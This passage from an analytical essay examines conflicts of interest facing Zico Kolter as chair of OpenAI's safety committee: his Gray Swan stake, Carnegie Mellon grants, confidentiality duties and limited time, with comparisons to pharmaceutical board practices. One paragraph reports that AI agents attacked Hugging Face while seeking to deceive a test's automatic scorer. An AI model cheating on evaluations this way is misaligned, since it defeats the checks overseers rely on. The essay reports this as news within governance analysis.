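OpenAI also reported that the nonprofit had no business dealings in 2024 with its directors or with companies they controlled. The public can learn very little about Gray Swan from this, because the question on the form covers only the nonprofit's own dealings and only companies in which insiders control more than 35%. OpenAI would not have to include a contract between Gray Swan and its for-profit business in the answer.

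Neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan appears to have said whether Kolter stays out of decisions that involve both companies. OpenAI has been more open about similar conflicts. When Christiano joined the committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced the limits on his government work. OpenAI also adopted protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. Gray Swan is not one of the four organisations in the assessor programme, but similar rules would suit it.

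Kolter could also give up any stake he holds. Dan Hendrycks, another Gray Swan co-founder, did so in 2024, after critics suggested he might profit from a California AI safety bill his nonprofit supported. Without a stake, Kolter would no longer gain financially from the company's growth, though he might still want it to do well.

### OpenAI's money at Carnegie Mellon

Kolter's university post creates a less obvious conflict. A department head influences hiring, promotions and raises, and people in his department study and criticise OpenAI's models and apply for jobs at OpenAI and its rivals.

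A junior professor who finds an embarrassing flaw in ChatGPT and will soon need Kolter's support for promotion might soften her conclusions without anyone asking her to. Kolter may be completely fair to her, and his own best-known paper embarrassed OpenAI, but she can't be sure he will be fair. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI might do the same. Such caution leaves no record, so a lack of complaints would prove little either way.

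OpenAI's nonprofit also awarded Carnegie Mellon $950,000 for "superalignment" research in 2024, according to its tax return. Among universities, only the University of California, Berkeley, received as much, and the award made up about an eighth of the nonprofit's grants that year. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team that May, so it probably chose the recipients before Kolter joined the board in August. The return doesn't show which researchers or department received the money. It also covers only the nonprofit, so it wouldn't include any research funding or free computing from the company.

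The sum is small beside Carnegie Mellon's research budget, but it could support several doctoral students for years. Kolter would have a reason to care about OpenAI's goodwill if his own group received some of the money, and a weaker reason if it went to a colleague in the department he heads.

American universities that take federal research grants, as Carnegie Mellon does, must have a policy on financial conflicts of interest. Researchers must disclose outside interests that could bias their funded research, and the university must manage, reduce or remove any conflict it finds. For example, it might require a researcher to mention a company tie in papers or let a colleague supervise a student whose project involves the company. Carnegie Mellon named Kolter's roles at Bosch and Gray Swan when it announced his OpenAI appointment, so it knew about these potential conflicts.

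These rules work best for a particular research project. If Kolter ran a federally funded study of OpenAI's models, for example, there would be a grant, a researcher and a financial interest to examine. The rules deal less well with the junior professor's worry about Kolter's power over her career. The university could protect her by having a dean or another senior professor decide her promotion whenever her work concerns OpenAI. Universities usually keep such arrangements private, so Carnegie Mellon may already have one.

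### What a director can say

A professor who finds a serious flaw in a widely used model would normally publish it after giving the developer time to respond, but a director who reads about the same flaw in a committee paper has to keep it confidential, because disclosing it could harm the organisation he serves. Kolter can't do both, and in November 2025 he acted as a director when he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

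Confidentiality can also affect his research. If his students independently discovered a weakness that he already knew about from OpenAI, he would have to avoid steering them towards it or away from it. He might find it simplest to keep his group off the subject, but the field would then lose some useful work. He has still published on AI security while on the board, including the 2025 study of attacks on AI agents, which he co-authored.

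His silence attracted more attention in September 2026, when TechCrunch reported that he had not commented on OpenAI's recent incidents. In December he did speak to TechCrunch, as Gray Swan's co-founder, about the results on cheating. "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default," he said, as Faisal reports. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer, which is the kind of behaviour Gray Swan was measuring. But Kolter does not appear to have discussed publicly what his committee did about cheating by OpenAI's agents.

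He may have good reasons. Members of Congress and state attorneys general were investigating the incident, and lawyers usually advise directors not to comment during an investigation. OpenAI had also filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and companies planning to list tend to restrict public statements because securities regulators may treat them as marketing.

When Christiano joined the committee, he published a frank view of the risks without revealing anything confidential. This would be harder for Kolter. Because Christiano was new, readers could not mistake his opinions for an account of what the committee had seen. If Kolter published the same warning after two years as chair, reporters would reasonably ask which OpenAI model had prompted it.

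Part of the problem would go away if the committee published a short account of its work each year. Kolter could then discuss anything in it without having to decide for himself in each interview what to reveal.

### Five hours a week

In its 2024 return, OpenAI reported that Kolter spent an average of five hours a week as a director. It gave the same figure for every other director, including Taylor, who chaired the board, and for the time Altman spent on the nonprofit. The figure looks like a standard estimate rather than a record of hours worked. Kolter may well have worked more, and probably does now.

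Five hours a week would be little time in a period like autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published the safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. At five hours a week, Kolter would have had about 38 hours for OpenAI between those dates. In that time the company also held back another model, proposed new safety documentation for its training runs and dismissed three safety researchers. Kolter may also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees.

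The pace of model releases may increase. Christiano noted in September that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own forecast ranged from several months to several years. A committee that struggles to review a new model every few weeks would find the job much harder if AI systems were designing the models.

Many American universities let professors spend about a day a week on outside work. Five hours for OpenAI would fit within that, but OpenAI, Gray Swan and Bosch together might not. Running a department is also a demanding job. Outsiders don't know how much time Gray Swan and Bosch take or whether Carnegie Mellon has reduced Kolter's teaching.

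Of his conflicts, the competing demands on his time seem the most likely to affect the committee's work, because even an honest, unbiased chair will miss things if he has only an hour to read a 200-page evaluation.

### How hospitals handled drug company boards

Medical schools faced a similar problem earlier. Anderson and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2014 that about 40% of the largest drug companies had at least one director who also held a leadership post, such as dean or hospital executive, at an academic medical centre. The companies paid these directors an average of more than $300,000 a year. They could influence which drugs their hospitals used, what medical students learned and which research went ahead, while also owing a duty to a drug company's shareholders.

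Kolter's position is better in that his fee was less than half as large and he owes his duty to a charity's mission instead of to shareholders. It is worse in that no American regulator has to approve an AI model, whereas the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a drug company can put it on the American market. If a conflict led Kolter's committee to make a bad decision about a model, OpenAI could still release it without a regulator's approval.

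In 2010 Partners HealthCare, which owned two of Harvard's main teaching hospitals, capped its senior officials' pay from outside boards at $5,000 for each day of actual work and barred them from accepting company stock. If Kolter worked the five hours a week that OpenAI reported, his 2024 fee came to about $4,100 per eight-hour day, which is within that cap. The stock ban is the more useful model for OpenAI because it removes the incentive a director would find hardest to ignore.

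Congress also passed a law in 2010 that requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, which anyone can look up in a public database. AI companies have no similar duty, so a student can't look up what an AI developer paid her professor. A similar database for AI would not show whether a payment had influenced anyone, but it would show Gray Swan's fees if it covered companies that researchers had founded.

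### Would disclosure and recusal be enough?

Kolter's defenders can argue that the committee needs somebody who understands how models fail, and that few such people have no ties to industry. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the organisations that evaluate AI companies, describes a similar tie at SaferAI, which rates 12 developers. Most of SaferAI's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so a financial tie doesn't always produce a favourable rating.

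The argument is partly right. A rule that excluded everyone with industry experience would have excluded Kolter and Christiano, the committee's only AI researchers. Kolter's experience of attacking models also makes him useful to the committee, and Gray Swan keeps that experience current. But the scarcity of experts explains only why he has ties. It doesn't justify keeping the details private or show that disclosure and recusal can deal with all of his conflicts.

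| Possible conflict | Would public disclosure help? | Would recusal help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's work for OpenAI | Yes, if it covered fees and Kolter's stake | Yes, for contracts and for judging Gray Swan's results |
| Power over colleagues who study OpenAI | Somewhat | Yes, if someone else decided their promotions |
| Confidentiality against openness | Only if the committee published more | No |
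| Lack of time | It would show the size of the problem | No, but fewer outside roles or more staff would |

If Kolter had to recuse himself from discussions of any model Gray Swan had tested, the committee would lose his judgment on red-teaming, the subject he knows best. Christiano can now lead those discussions, which makes recusal much more practical than it was during Kolter's first two years. The remaining four members could still split evenly on a release, and California's memorandum has no rule for breaking a tie.
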